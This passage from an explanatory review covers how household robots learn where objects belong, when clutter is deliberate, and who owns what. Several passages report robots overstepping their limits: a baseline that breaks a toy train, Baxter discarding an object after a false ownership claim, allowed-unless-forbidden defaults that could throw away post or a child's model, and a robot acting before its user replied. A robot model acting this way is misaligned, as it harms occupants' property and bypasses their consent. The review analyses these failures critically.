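If NeatNet puts Maya's keys in the wrong place, she cannot find out why by looking at its vector. TidyBot's rule is at least readable, but it gives no reason. Fashae and colleagues wanted a model whose reasons people would recognise, and proposed four:

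- **Spatial practicality:** the thing fits well in that part of the room.
- **Habitual convenience:** things in frequent use are easy to reach.
- **Semantic coherence:** things that people use together stay together.
- **Commonsense appropriateness:** the thing is where most people would expect it.

After each task, their participants rated how much they agreed with twelve statements, three for each reason, such as "I considered how often I use each item when deciding placement". The answers fell into four clusters that largely matched the proposed reasons, though some statements fitted two of them. The overlap makes sense, since keeping mugs by the kettle is both a habit and a good use of space.

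People who gave more weight to statements about spatial practicality, semantic coherence or habit tended to be more satisfied with their arrangement. A one-standard-deviation increase in that weight went with roughly triple the odds of higher satisfaction for practicality and coherence, and nearly double for habit. The link was weaker for common expectation and could have been due to chance. Fashae and colleagues suggest that people use common expectation to rule out unsafe or odd places, then use the other reasons to choose among the rest.

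The team then turned the reasons into scores between 0 and 1 and added them up, weighted by the person's questionnaire answers:

R = w₁ × practicality + w₂ × habit + w₃ × grouping + w₄ × expectation

The habit score, for example, is 1 minus the average of (use − reach)², where "use" is how often the person uses the object compared with the most-used one, and "reach" is how accessible the receptacle is. Suppose Maya uses her mug more than anything else, so its use is 1. For the mug, (use − reach)² is 0.01 on an open shelf with a reach of 0.9 and 0.64 in a top cupboard with a reach of 0.2. A planner then tries many sequences of placements, concentrates on the promising ones, and keeps the arrangement with the highest R.

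Fashae and colleagues demonstrated the planner on four participants who weighted their priorities differently, with ten objects each. It matched nine of the ten placements chosen by the participant who cared most about grouping, eight for the one who cared most about habit, six for the one who cared most about practicality, and four for the one who weighted everything equally. Some of the misses were absurd. The planner put the throw pillow in a decorative bowl in both living rooms, and for one person it left the Lego on the sofa instead of in the cupboard they had chosen.

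These results do not show that the weights helped. Both higher scores came from kitchens, where people agree more anyway, and the planner's information about usual places came from all the participants. A fairer test, which the researchers did not run, would use one person's weights and score the result against another person's arrangement. The approach is more promising as a way to explain and adjust a robot's choices. The robot could tell Maya that it put the scissors in the front drawer because she uses them every day. If she preferred them with the sewing things, she could raise the weight for grouping.

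### Scoring against several acceptable places

A benchmark can allow for people's tolerance by accepting more than one answer. *RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 500 simulated household scenes, listing the acceptable containers for each object in order of priority, based on the object's properties and function as well as safety and hygiene. Sharp tools, for example, belong in a closed container. A vision-language model looks at the containers and their contents, then lists entries in the form "Action (Object, Container)". The four possible actions are placing an object, tossing it, opening a container and closing one. The score for a scene is the fraction of objects with an acceptable container, and the overall score is the average over scenes. A stricter version counts an object only if the robot also carries out the action.

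The model chose an acceptable container for 92.7% of objects without any examples of a person's preferences, and for 94.6% with them. TidyBot scored 90.7% without examples and 85.7% with them, although it beat the model in living rooms in both cases. TidyBot's average fell because its bedroom score dropped from 89.3% to 71.9% with examples, which Sun and colleagues do not explain. Results were worse in a physical robot test with 12 objects and three containers on a workbench, where the best version put seven objects into an acceptable container.

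In Wu and colleagues' test, a language model without examples was right less than half the time. Newer models explain some of the higher scores on RoboTidy, but the scoring probably matters more. Wu and colleagues accepted only the place that one person wanted, while Sun and colleagues accepted any place on their list. A score above 90% on RoboTidy therefore shows that a robot mostly avoids silly places, which it could do without any information about Maya. A list is still a good idea for a real home if the people who live there write it.

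### What the methods take for granted

All these methods model the taste of one person. When a robot running Abdo and colleagues' program looks at a kitchen shelf, it records items placed together as a single user's preference. If Tom put the tea beside the coffee and Ines keeps her food apart from everyone else's, the program would learn a combined taste that nobody in the home has. Fashae and colleagues' participants arranged their objects alone, but some mentioned other people when explaining their choices, and one mentioned a toddler. Predicting each occupant's preferences more accurately would not settle what the robot should do when those preferences conflict.

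The methods also assume that where an object belongs doesn't change. ContextSortLM and RoboTidy allow an object several places, but those places don't change with the time of day or with whether someone is in the middle of something. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, makes the same assumption. It gives the robot a "household memory" that states where belongings go. The robot must return misplaced things and leave correctly placed ones alone, so Ines's half-drunk tea counts as misplaced as soon as she puts it down on the table.

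Most of them also assume that the robot should place every object. Ramachandruni and Chernova let people leave out objects they thought irrelevant, but tested the programs only on objects that people had put somewhere. Fashae and colleagues had participants place everything, and one person used the coffee table for things that did not belong in the living room because there was no better option. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) criticise earlier work for this assumption and train a program that can also leave an object unplaced.

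Leaving an object unplaced because it does not suit the arrangement is different from leaving it because it belongs to someone else. *EgoAsk* (2026) counts ownership, emotional value and preferred places among the things a household robot needs to know about people's objects. None of the placement methods above takes ownership or emotional value as an input. If the e-reader on the table belongs to Ines, the robot still puts it in Maya's desk drawer under the electronics rule, or on Maya's bookshelf under the corrected rule.

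## How can it tell a mess from something left there on purpose?

A robot that has learned where Tom keeps his letters can still make a mistake by putting one away, because Tom may have left it on the table as a reminder. A letter left out on purpose looks the same on camera as one he forgot.

### What a messy table can be for

Malone (1983), in *How do people organize their desks?*, found that office workers used their desks to remind themselves of things to do, as well as to find information. They put some papers in labelled files and others in piles, and a pile in plain view often stood for unfinished work. Filing such a pile would remove the reminder, even if no papers were lost.

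The cognitive scientist David Kirsh gives a more general account in *The Intelligent Use of Space* (1995), which draws on videos of people cooking, packing and assembling things, and on everyday examples such as leaving a roll of film by the door as a reminder to get it developed. Kirsh calls an arrangement purely informational if an all-knowing adviser could replace it by answering a question. Such an adviser would let Kirsh keep the film anywhere, but without one, the film may stay undeveloped if a robot returns it to the shelf, even though the robot has done no visible damage.

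Some arrangements signal that there is something to remember without showing what it is. Kirsh calls these markers, and describes a cook who cut a stick of butter nearly in two and laid the knife on the half she had measured. Tom's opened letter, a bill, could be a marker too. A robot could read the amount and the due date, but it couldn't learn from the paper that Tom put it by his chair to pay after dinner.

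The arrangement of Leo's loose pieces may carry more detailed information. People who repair things often lay out the parts in the order they will need them, so that they don't have to remember it. One of Kirsh's reviewers had learned from his father to put the parts of a dismantled bicycle on a sheet of newspaper, which kept them together and made people less likely to kick them about. If Leo has sorted his bricks by building step, a robot that regroups them by colour will make the model harder to build, even though the table will look neater. Kirsh warns that a novice may not see the information an expert has stored in an arrangement, so a robot unfamiliar with Leo's model may not recognize how he has sorted the bricks.

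Not every mess is useful, though. Kirsh mostly watched skilled people in the middle of a task, whereas a family table also collects things that nobody got round to throwing away. Kirsh says that even carpenters tidy up periodically, "but not completely", because scraps of wood come in handy. If they keep too many, they stop noticing the useful ones. A robot that assumed all disorder was deliberate would never tidy anything, so it needs some evidence of what people have left out on purpose.

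### Inferring care from what has survived

A robot can get some evidence from the room itself. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds on the observation that people have already shaped the places they live in to suit themselves. In the paper's example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is still intact although Alice has been walking around the room. If she didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does mind and goes around it.

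To write this as a formula, let s₀ be the room as the robot first sees it, and let θ be a list of weights for how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature of a room, such as the number of broken vases. Then

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over every past that ends in s₀

best θ = the θ that makes p(s₀ | θ) largest

A "past" is a complete sequence of Alice's positions and actions. The program assumes she usually picks the best action according to θ, and chooses almost at random when the options are about equally good. It calculates how likely each past would be for a given θ, adds up the probabilities of the pasts that end with the room as it is now, and adjusts θ to raise the total.

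Suppose Maya has crossed a room ten times and the shortest path runs over a vase. If she did not care about the vase, she might take that path half the time, and the probability of the vase surviving all ten crossings would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If she cared and hit it by accident only once in a hundred crossings, the probability would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. An intact vase is therefore about 900 times as likely if she cares, whereas after a single crossing it would be only twice as likely. If the vase stood in a corner where nobody walks, it would survive either way, so the robot could not learn from it whether she cares.

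Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grid worlds against simpler ways of avoiding side effects, meaning changes that the robot's instructions neither asked for nor ruled out. One of these simpler methods penalised any departure from the starting state. It spared the vase, but in a room with a moving toy train it immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. Shah and colleagues' program left both the vase and the train intact. In another test, the program had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, and began picking more. But a robot that reasoned this way about Leo's table might finish his model for him. Shah and colleagues say it is unclear whether robots should take on tasks they have only inferred.

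The program failed the corner test when it was given Alice's starting position. She would never have passed the vase from there, so the program had no evidence that she cared about it, and walked over it. Without her starting position, the program also considered routes she could have taken past the vase, and it avoided the vase. The program has to assume how long Alice has been in the room. If the assumed time is too long, it still tends to learn what to avoid but misjudges what she wants done. For example, if it assumes she took a hundred steps to pick two apples, she will not seem keen on apples.

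The method has a deeper problem with tidying, because the preferences it infers mostly favour leaving the room as it is, while the instruction to tidy calls for change. Shah and colleagues add the two together, weighting the instruction by a factor λ. They could tune λ because they knew what the simulated Alice wanted, but nobody can supply that information for a real table.

The reasoning is also much stronger for some objects than for others. The vase is informative because keeping it whole took some effort. The same is true of Leo's model, since four people have presumably eaten around it without knocking it apart. A receipt stays on a table without any effort, so its presence is weak evidence that somebody wants it there.

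The program also had to be given, in advance, a model of how its world works and the features that might matter, and it modelled only one person. Shah and colleagues suggest a future version for several people, in which everyone shares the conditions to preserve (don't break vases) but each has separate tasks. Lindner, Shah and colleagues removed some of the other restrictions in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) by having the program learn the relevant features and learn to simulate actions backwards. It could then reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot. This is a much harder setting than a grid, but still far simpler than a table that four people share.

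### Taking a closer look

An object's condition can also show whether someone cares about it. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Lego sports car on a desk. The robot should put the car away if it is a toddler's toy, but leave it on display if someone has carefully built it from a thousand pieces.

Their robot starts with a list of the objects on the surface. For each object, a language model generates reasoning about how to tidy it and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a toy car is made of Lego bricks. The model then selects one of five camera angles for answering the question. The robot takes a close-up from that angle, and a vision-language model outputs yes, no or unknown. After up to five rounds, the language model selects one of five ways to deal with the object.

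To test this, Kwon and colleagues had 51 people photograph cluttered surfaces at home or at work. The resulting collection, MessySurfaces, has 308 objects on 70 surfaces, 45 of which are office desks. Each object has five close-ups, which stand in for a robot moving its camera. A language model wrote the five options, each pairing a possible state of the object with an action. Five annotators chose the best one, and the majority's choice counted as correct. The researchers also set up two surfaces with 11 objects for a real robot arm, and made sure the sensible choice for each object was clear.

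The table shows the full method's lead, in percentage points, over three simpler versions. Each figure is an average across two sets of answers to the follow-up questions, one from the vision-language model and one from people.

| Simpler version | MessySurfaces | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| No questions, only the list of objects | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Questions answered from one picture of the whole surface | 6 | 18 |
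| Close-ups, but with plain factual questions ("Does the cup have a logo?") | 5 | 13.5 |
| Average | 12.9 | 15 |

On MessySurfaces, only the 27.7-point gain was too large to attribute to chance. Most of the benefit there came from learning anything about an object's condition, and it is uncertain how much a well-chosen question or angle adds. The robot results are consistent with this, but they cover only 11 objects, so the 18-point difference amounts to two objects.

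The method can miss that an object is in use, which matters a great deal for reminders and unfinished projects. Because every question has to be answerable from a picture, Kwon and colleagues instruct the language model, "DO NOT ask whether the object is currently being used." The model may ask whether a cable is plugged in, which is a visible sign of use, but Tom's bill has no such sign.

The correct answers also came from strangers, who agreed with each other only 67% of the time. Even a person who had seen all the photographs did not always choose the majority's answer. Kwon and colleagues suspected that personal preferences were missing, and examined nine questions that this person and the program had got wrong in the same way. One participant attributed eight of them to a missing preference, such as whether a little dust on a keyboard is acceptable, and said what each preference would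 be. The researchers used one of the eight to adjust their prompt. When they added the stated preferences, accuracy on the other seven rose by 86%, or six questions. The test was tiny, and the participant inferred the preferences from known disagreements, so it shows that the program can follow a stated preference, but not that the desks' owners held those preferences.

### Letting the robot answer "unplaced"

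Kwon and colleagues often included an option to leave an object as it was. Collin and Ayub's program APOLLO, from June 2026, similarly adds "unplaced" to the list of surfaces and learns when to choose it.

Its main part is a small embedding model, which represents every object and every surface by 32 numbers. It trains separately for each person and room, on five earlier arrangements. The program hides some of the objects in them and adjusts the numbers until the model puts the objects back correctly. For a new object, it calculates

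score = object · (surface + things already on it + α × whole room) + b

Each word in the formula stands for a list of 32 numbers, and the dot works as in the collaborative-filtering formula. The lists for "things already on it" and "whole room" are averages. α sets how much the rest of the room matters for that surface, and b is higher for surfaces the person uses often. "Unplaced" has its own numbers, just as a shelf does, so the model can learn which kinds of things a person tends to leave out of a room.

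The program converts the scores into probabilities and compares the top two. If the desk drawer gets 41% and "unplaced" gets 38%, the margin is 3 points. In the test with unplaced objects, the program sent an object to a large language model whenever the margin was below 5 points, which happened for 57% of the objects. The model received the same kind of prompt as ContextSortLM, the rule-writing program described earlier.

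Collin and Ayub had no suitable data from real homes, so they generated some with a language model. They simulated 30 users, three for each of ten styles, such as "Cluttercore" (everything on show) and "Exclusionist" (most things excluded). Each user had five rooms and arranged each one six times, giving 150 environments and 900 arrangements. Of the objects in the data, 17% were unplaced. That share depends partly on the researchers' decision to keep a random 40% of the objects the model had left unplaced and drop the rest. They did not check the preferences with people, and they say the data cannot replace tests with real users.

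| Program | All objects | Objects that had a place | Objects to leave unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM, with "unplaced" allowed | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Embedding model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO (both) | 39% | 25% | 47% |

APOLLO placed more than half of the objects it should have left unplaced. In doubtful cases it consulted a language model, which made it better at finding places for objects but worse at abstaining. In the most complex third of the rooms, its score for abstaining fell to 38%.

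The overall score needs to be compared with that of a program that never places anything, which Collin and Ayub do not report. Such a program would score roughly 30%, which is better than ContextSortLM and not very far behind APOLLO. This is because the share of objects awaiting a decision that belonged in "unplaced" averaged about 30% over the ten styles, ranging from 3% for Cluttercore to 72% for Exclusionist.

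The label "unplaced" also doesn't distinguish objects the robot can put away from objects it must leave alone. Collin and Ayub use it for objects that are irrelevant to how the user wants the room organized. A hammer on the kitchen table is irrelevant to the kitchen, and its owner would probably be glad to have it taken to the toolbox. Leo's model is just as irrelevant to the dining table, but the robot must not touch it.

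### How far appearance goes

Some recent systems explicitly check whether the robot should move an object. In *MessyNav* (2026), a robot that clears its own path sends a camera image to a vision-language model with two questions about each object: whether the robot can move it and whether it should. The prompt includes possible damage to the robot or its surroundings as a reason not to move something. Tom's letter would pass both tests, since it is light and moving it damages nothing.

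A more cautious robot can leave alone whatever it does not understand. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that waited until a desk was unoccupied and then loaded a set of tidying rules, noting that "visual presence alone does not justify discarding" the things on it. It threw away one bottle after confirming that it was empty. It left a laptop, a charging power bank and everything whose state was uncertain. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no error rate, and such caution leaves most of the desk as it was. The robot sent its user a message before acting but did not wait for a reply, although it had a tool for asking questions.

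Watching for longer helps with things that people use and then put down. The system in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) observes one person at a desk through the day and writes rules for when to help, including when to put away things the person seems to have finished with. It might learn that Ines comes back for her tea. But a reminder is useful even when nobody touches it, so a robot that takes disuse as a sign that someone has finished will clear away Tom's bill while he still needs it.

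People can give the robot information that its camera can't. In one task from *RobotAgentBench*, Emma is going out to work, and according to the robot's household memory, her water bottle and glasses case belong in the open bag. Without that entry, the robot might reasonably put the bottle in the kitchen. Ines's receipt has no such entry. It would lie on the table all week whether she had forgotten it or was waiting until Saturday to return the coat, so the robot couldn't tell which was true by watching it.

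## Whose thing is it, and what may be done with it?

A robot that cannot tell why the receipt is on the table could still treat it correctly if it knew that the receipt belongs to Ines and that only she may throw it away. It needs both facts, because knowing who owns a thing is not enough to determine what other people may do with it. For example, anyone may move Ines's mug to make room for a plate, but hardly anyone may give it away.

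### A bundle of permissions

Ownership is easier to handle as a bundle of separate permissions. *Being here First*, a psychological study of children's attitudes to immigrants, names three: using the thing, deciding whether to keep it, and a "gatekeeper right" to let other people use it or stop them. For a robot it helps to list the permissions by action. Maya's household might divide them like this:

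| Action | A mug Ines brought with her | A library book Tom borrowed | A parcel addressed to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Move | Anyone | Anyone, within the home | Anyone, as far as her door |
| Use | Ines, and others if she doesn't mind | Tom, and probably his family | Ines |
| Open | (does not apply) | Anyone | Ines |
| Lend | Ines | The library | Ines |
| Discard | Ines | The library | Ines |

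A robot normally acts for somebody, so it has to check whether that person is allowed to take that action on that object. Maya can send the robot to Ines's door with the parcel, but she cannot have it open the parcel, because she may not open it herself. In a program, the check takes three inputs, allowed(person, action, object), so labelling the parcel "Ines's" does not provide enough information.

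The person who has a thing is also not always its owner. Tom possesses the library book, meaning it is under his physical control, and the library has given him permission to keep it for a few weeks. Nobody from the library will appear on the robot's cameras during that time. Suppose Ines had no mug of her own and drank from one of Maya's every morning. Ines would be the mug's habitual user, but Maya would hold the permissions to lend it and discard it, and the cameras would record the same breakfasts as if the mug belonged to Ines.

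Habitual use still matters. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research on people's feeling that a thing is theirs, whatever its legal status. The feeling depends on how much they control the thing, how well they know it and how much effort they have put into it, and merely touching it can strengthen the feeling. Ines might well mind if the robot served a visitor a drink in "her" mug, even though the mug was Maya's.

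### How people work out owners

People often identify owners without asking. *Exploring the first possessor bias in children* (Noles and Keil, 2019) reports that three-year-olds already share the adult rule of thumb that whoever had a thing first owns it, when nothing else decides the matter. Children also go by who is near a thing, who gives others permission to use it, and who made it or put work into it. *Why Children Believe They Are Owned* notes that children and adults also often judge that people own the things found on their land.

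These cues can mislead. Noles and Keil told 40 children and 20 adults stories about giving, selling, lending and losing things. The seven- and eight-year-olds still tended to see the first possessor as the owner after a thing had changed hands, but the nine- and ten-year-olds did not. This tendency mostly disappeared when the children took part in the exchange themselves.

### A robot that learns owners and rules

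Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, gave a robot similar cues and rules about what it may do to owned things. Their program stores ownership as a graph linking objects to people, and each link carries the probability that the person owns the object. The probabilities for one object may add up to more than 1, so Maya and Tom can each own the sofa with probability 1.

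The rules forbid an action under some condition. One example is

```
forbid trash if ownedBy any
```

where "any" stands for any person the robot knows of. Other conditions concern an object's colour or the area it is in. A separate list holds exceptions for single objects. Blake might let the robot handle all of Blake's possessions except a favourite pencil, for instance, and the robot checks this list before it acts.

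The robot gets most of this knowledge from corrections. Tan and colleagues point out that when someone stops the robot with "Don't, that's Casey's!", the remark conveys an ownership claim, a ban on touching that object, and a general rule that explains the ban. The program can accept all three as input.

When the program receives only a ban, it looks for a rule that would explain the ban. Suppose Maya forbids the robot to throw away Ines's white mug, having earlier let it throw away a white paper napkin from the same table. The program starts with a rule against throwing anything away, then adds conditions so that the rule still covers the mug but as few permitted cases as possible. It keeps the condition "owned by someone" because, unlike "white" and "on the table", that condition excludes the napkin. If Maya later permits something a rule forbids, the program narrows the rule to exclude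 that case. If she states a rule outright, the program accepts it but narrows it where it conflicts with earlier examples, assuming that people leave out details the context supplies.

To guess the owners of things nobody has claimed, the program trains a separate classifier for each person. The inputs are the object's position, its colour and how recently each person handled it. A ban can then raise or lower the guess through Bayes' rule:

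P(Ines owns it | ban) = P(ban | Ines owns it) × P(Ines owns it) / P(ban)

Say the classifier gives a probability of 0.3 that a scarf is Ines's. If it is hers, someone will certainly forbid the robot to throw it away. If it is not, there is still a 0.1 chance of a ban for some other reason. Then

P(ban) = 1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37

P(Ines owns it | ban) = 0.3 / 0.37 ≈ 0.81

So the words "don't throw that away" are enough to conclude that Ines probably owns the scarf, although nobody mentioned her. They are weaker evidence when someone else might own it. If Tom is just as likely to own the scarf, independently of Ines, and would protect it just as surely, the chance of a ban when it isn't hers rises from 0.1 to 0.37, and the probability that she owns it is only about 0.54. This is because the ban suggests that the scarf has an owner without indicating which of them it is.

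A ban on an object that looks unowned could mean that the program has misjudged who owns the object or that a rule is missing. As a rough test, the program learns a new rule if its existing rules contradict more than 10% of the instructions it has received, and otherwise revises its estimate of the owner.

### What the tests found

Tan and colleagues simulated 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks, and five belonged to nobody. The hidden rules forbade throwing away owned blocks, picking up one particular person's blocks and collecting red ones. The program had to work out the rules from permissions for single blocks. The table gives the share of permissions that its inferred rules predicted correctly, averaged over 100 trials.

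| Permissions given | Owners known for certain | Owners known with 40–80% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A program that allowed everything would have scored 58.3%. Rules learned from few examples often differed in meaning from the real ones, even where they gave the right answers.

When the researchers labeled half the blocks with their owners, the program predicted the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy. The simulation made this fairly easy because each person's blocks lay in a separate cluster. Owners also touched their blocks about every ten seconds on average, while everyone else touched them about every thousand seconds. The classifiers would have far less information if four people kept their things on one table.

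In another test, the program had to throw away every block that the rules allowed. It started without knowing the rules or who owned the blocks, and it was corrected after each mistake. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes over 20 blocks, compared with 15 if it had treated every block as allowed. The program learned quickly, but in a home someone would still have to step in about six times before the table was clear.

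The team also ran the program on Baxter, a two-armed research robot. When a person said "No Baxter, that's mine!" as the robot was about to throw away a red object, it left the other red objects alone too, correctly predicting that they had the same owner. When a second person told it to throw away something that belonged to the first, it apologised and refused. The second person then claimed to be the sole owner, and the robot threw the object away. It had no way to question the claim, so in a shared home anyone willing to lie could use it to get rid of other people's things.

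### Allowed unless forbidden

The program allows anything that no rule forbids. This keeps the list of rules short and does little harm in a laboratory with someone watching. On its first day in Maya's home, however, the robot would have no rules and could throw away the post, the receipt and the model until somebody stopped it. It would also learn what it may not open or lend only when somebody stopped it.

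Treating silence as approval makes the problem worse. In the clearing test, the program stored its own prediction as a confirmed example whenever it received no correction. That was sound because the simulated instructor caught every mistake. While Maya is at work, nobody is there to correct the robot, so it would count each thing it had thrown away as further evidence that it may throw such things away.

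It seems better to choose the default by action than to use one default for everything. The robot could touch things and shift them slightly unless someone has forbidden it, but open, lend or discard them only with permission from someone entitled to give it. If it needed explicit permission for everything, it could not lift a mug to wipe under it without asking.

### One threshold for every action

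The program also uses a single threshold, set by the user, to decide when a rule is certain enough to obey. In Tan and colleagues' example, the robot assigns a 75% probability to a wallet belonging to the one person it knows. The rule against throwing away owned things then has a value of 0.75, and the robot keeps the wallet only if the threshold is below 0.75, so with a threshold of 0.8 it throws away a wallet that probably belongs to somebody.

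A threshold of 5% would protect the wallet. But if Ines has also told the robot not to pick up her things, the same threshold would stop it from picking up a sock with a 10% chance of being hers. Putting a sock in the wrong basket wastes a minute of someone's time, while throwing away a wallet may cost its owner hundreds of pounds, so the robot needs a far lower threshold for discarding things than for moving them. These consequences also affect when the robot should ask first.

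### Choosing which owners to ask about

Asking is the surest way to learn who owns what, but nobody wants to answer a question about every object in the house. Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues, in *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects*, therefore built ActOwL, which picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about owners now − expected uncertainty after the answer

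If an umbrella is equally likely to be Tom's or Ines's, the uncertainty about its owner is 1 bit. For a jacket that is 80% likely to be Tom's, it is 0.72 bits. The robot therefore learns more by asking about the umbrella, assuming the reply establishes who owns it. ActOwL estimates this gain by simulating answers from its current model and measuring how much each would change the model. It also assumes that people keep their things close together and own similar-looking ones, so an answer about one object shifts the estimates for others.

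ActOwL first uses a language model to classify objects as shared or individually owned, based on the name of each kind of object, and then asks only about those it classifies as individually owned. This worked well in a simulated home with 12 objects. In a second simulation with 20, Hashimoto and colleagues found that the language model misclassified individually owned boxes as shared, so the robot never asked about them, and a version without the classification step did better. In a real laboratory with seven people and 48 objects, the robot needed about 40 questions. Choosing them by information gain was only slightly better than choosing them at random, because colleagues' desks hold much the same things.

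Information gain also doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. If the 80% object were a passport instead of a jacket, the robot would still ask about the umbrella first.

Several of the same researchers later built COIN, the system in *Whose Is This?*. COIN gives a language model the role and occupation of each person in the home, a summary of who has used the object and how, and a list of nearby or similar objects. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each possible owner. A statistical method called conformal prediction then uses objects with known owners to set a cutoff that the true owner should pass at least 80% of the time. If the scores of those who pass are not high enough, the robot asks.

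Hashimoto and colleagues tested COIN on a simulated family of three with 34 objects. They compared it with simple rules that pick the last or the most frequent user as the owner. The last-user rule uses only one idea from Tan and colleagues' program. The table shows how often each method identified exactly the right set of owners.

| Method | Used by one person | Sometimes used by non-owners | Used about equally by several people |
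|---|---|---|---|
| Last user | 100% | 60% | 11% |
| Most frequent user | 100% | 73% | 11% |
| COIN | 98% | 99% | 100% |

COIN got 98.8% right overall, but it asked 28.4 questions about 34 objects. Without questions it got 57.4% right, less than the last-user rule (58.8%) and the most-frequent-user rule (64.7%). Knowing the family's roles and habits saved the robot only four or five questions, even though the researchers had chosen some objects to match those roles, such as a computer for the father, who works in an office. In a family where the computer is the mother's, the same background information could point to the wrong person. Errors can also spread from one object to another. COIN assigned one cup to the mother although it was the son's, because its guesses about related objects supported each other.

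### Watching who uses what

A robot can also learn who owns what without asking anybody. In *An Interactive Learning Framework for Item Ownership Relationship in Service Robots*, Hu, Ge and colleagues (2023) proposed a system that labels a cup with the name of the person seen drinking from it. The system cannot detect by itself that an item has changed owners, so the new owner has to hold the item up to the robot. They had not yet evaluated the system.

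The robot in *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) recognises people and individual objects when it sees them again, and records who did what with which object, where and when. To identify an object's owner, it uses a language model that weighs these records and outputs a name, "shared" or "unknown". Drinking from a cup is stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and standing near it doesn't count as evidence. The robot works out the answer afresh each time, so new evidence can change it.

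On 30 questions about three hours of sitcom footage, COOL was right 84% of the time. When the researchers swapped people's identities in half the observations, accuracy dropped to 50%, so a robot that confuses Maya with Ines will also confuse their belongings. In a real office, a four-legged robot completed at least nine out of ten runs on each of four tasks that involved ownership, such as finding one person's backpack among others. That error rate is acceptable for fetching, because going to the wrong backpack is easy to correct, but not for disposal, because throwing away the wrong one is hard to undo.

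Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the ownership of borrowed or briefly handled things remains uncertain, and that long-term observation of people raises privacy concerns. In a longer run, the robot chose where to watch and spent more time in rooms with people in them. In Maya's home, that would mean following the family around to learn who owns what.

It would still get the library book wrong. Tom is the only person it ever sees reading the book, so it would probably name him as the owner. The library cannot be a candidate, because COOL can choose only from people it has seen, and COIN only from people on its list.

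Of these systems, *EgoAsk* comes closest to covering the bundle of permissions. It uses smart glasses to ask separate questions about who owns a thing, how it is usually used and whether others may use it, while the wearer is handling it. Someone drinking coffee might hear the system ask whose mug it is. In a study with 18 people tidying in a mock home, 11 preferred this to teaching the robot unprompted or answering questions afterwards, though some found the questions interrupted them.

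### Joint property, gifts, children and guests

The graph in Tan and colleagues' program can record that Maya and Tom both own the sofa, but the rules cannot express what joint ownership implies. A rule names an action and an object, but not the person giving the order. The rule `forbid trash if ownedBy any` therefore stops the robot from throwing out Tom's old shoes, even at his request, unless he adds an exception for them. An exception for the sofa would look the same whether one owner had agreed or both. Tan and colleagues leave borrowing, rights and duties, and conflicts between rules to future work.

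COIN can name several owners for an object, but its 80% guarantee is weaker for joint property than the paper states. Hashimoto and colleagues calibrate the cutoff on whichever true owner has the highest score, so the guarantee is only that at least one owner will pass, not all of them. The test also favored COIN on joint property, because eight of the nine things that people used about equally had several owners in the answer key. In Maya's home, Ines may use the plates as often as anyone but own none of them.

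A gift changes an object's owner immediately, but past handling still points to the previous owner. If Maya gives Tom a camera that she has used for years, a robot that relies on handling records will still treat it as hers, which is a first-possessor bias of its own. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2018) found that Chinese children judged gifts correctly from about the age of four, but those children heard a story in which one child gave the other a toy. Giving and lending look the same on camera, so the robot would have to hear what was said or ask.

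The bundle of rights over Leo's things is split between him and his parents. Maya paid for the bricks, but Leo built the model, and both children and adults tend to think a thing belongs to the person who made it. It would be reasonable for Leo to decide whether anyone may take the model apart, and for his parents to decide whether he may sell the tablet. The right to discard is the hardest to assign. Noles and Keil report that children do not think owners have the right to destroy their own property. If Leo loses his temper and tells the robot to throw his model away, the robot should probably wait, even though the model is his.

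The graph does not include guests, so the robot may misjudge who owns their things. If a friend of Ines's leaves a hat on a chair, the classifiers may assign it to whoever usually sits there, much as people assume that the householder owns whatever they find in the house. If the classifiers instead give every occupant a low probability, the robot treats the hat as unowned and may throw it away, since no rule forbids throwing away unowned things. Even a toy lying next to the bin can belong to somebody. The adults in Li, Qi and colleagues' study all agreed that such a toy belonged to its finder, but they knew that the first owner had thrown it away, whereas a robot might detect only that it was lying there. One remedy is to add an unknown person to the graph as a possible owner of every object, and to lower that person's probability only when there is positive evidence that the object is rubbish.

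## Who decides about a shared room?

Four people use the table and disagree about how clear it should be. The robot can't settle this from who owns each item, so it needs a rule for combining their wishes.

Suppose the robot can clear the table completely, leave it as it is, or clear half of it by putting away the adults' things and Leo's loose pieces but leaving his model where it stands. Each occupant rates the three options from 0 to 10.

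| | Clear the table | Leave it | Clear half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Tom | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Ines | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Leo | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 27 | 18 | 24 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If Maya decides as the account holder, the robot clears the whole table, because she likes that best. A majority vote gives the same result, three to one, as does picking the option with the highest total rating. A rule that protects the worst-off occupant picks the option whose lowest rating is highest. Here that is clearing half the table, which nobody rates below 5, whereas Leo rates clearing all of it 0.

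Two further rules divide up the decision instead of combining the ratings. If each owner has a veto over their own things, Leo can keep his model in place however the others vote. He could also veto moving the loose pieces, and the robot would then clear only the post, the mug and the receipt, an option that nobody rated. If each person decides for their own zone, nobody can decide about a table that four people share, because it is in no one's zone.

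### Letting the account holder decide

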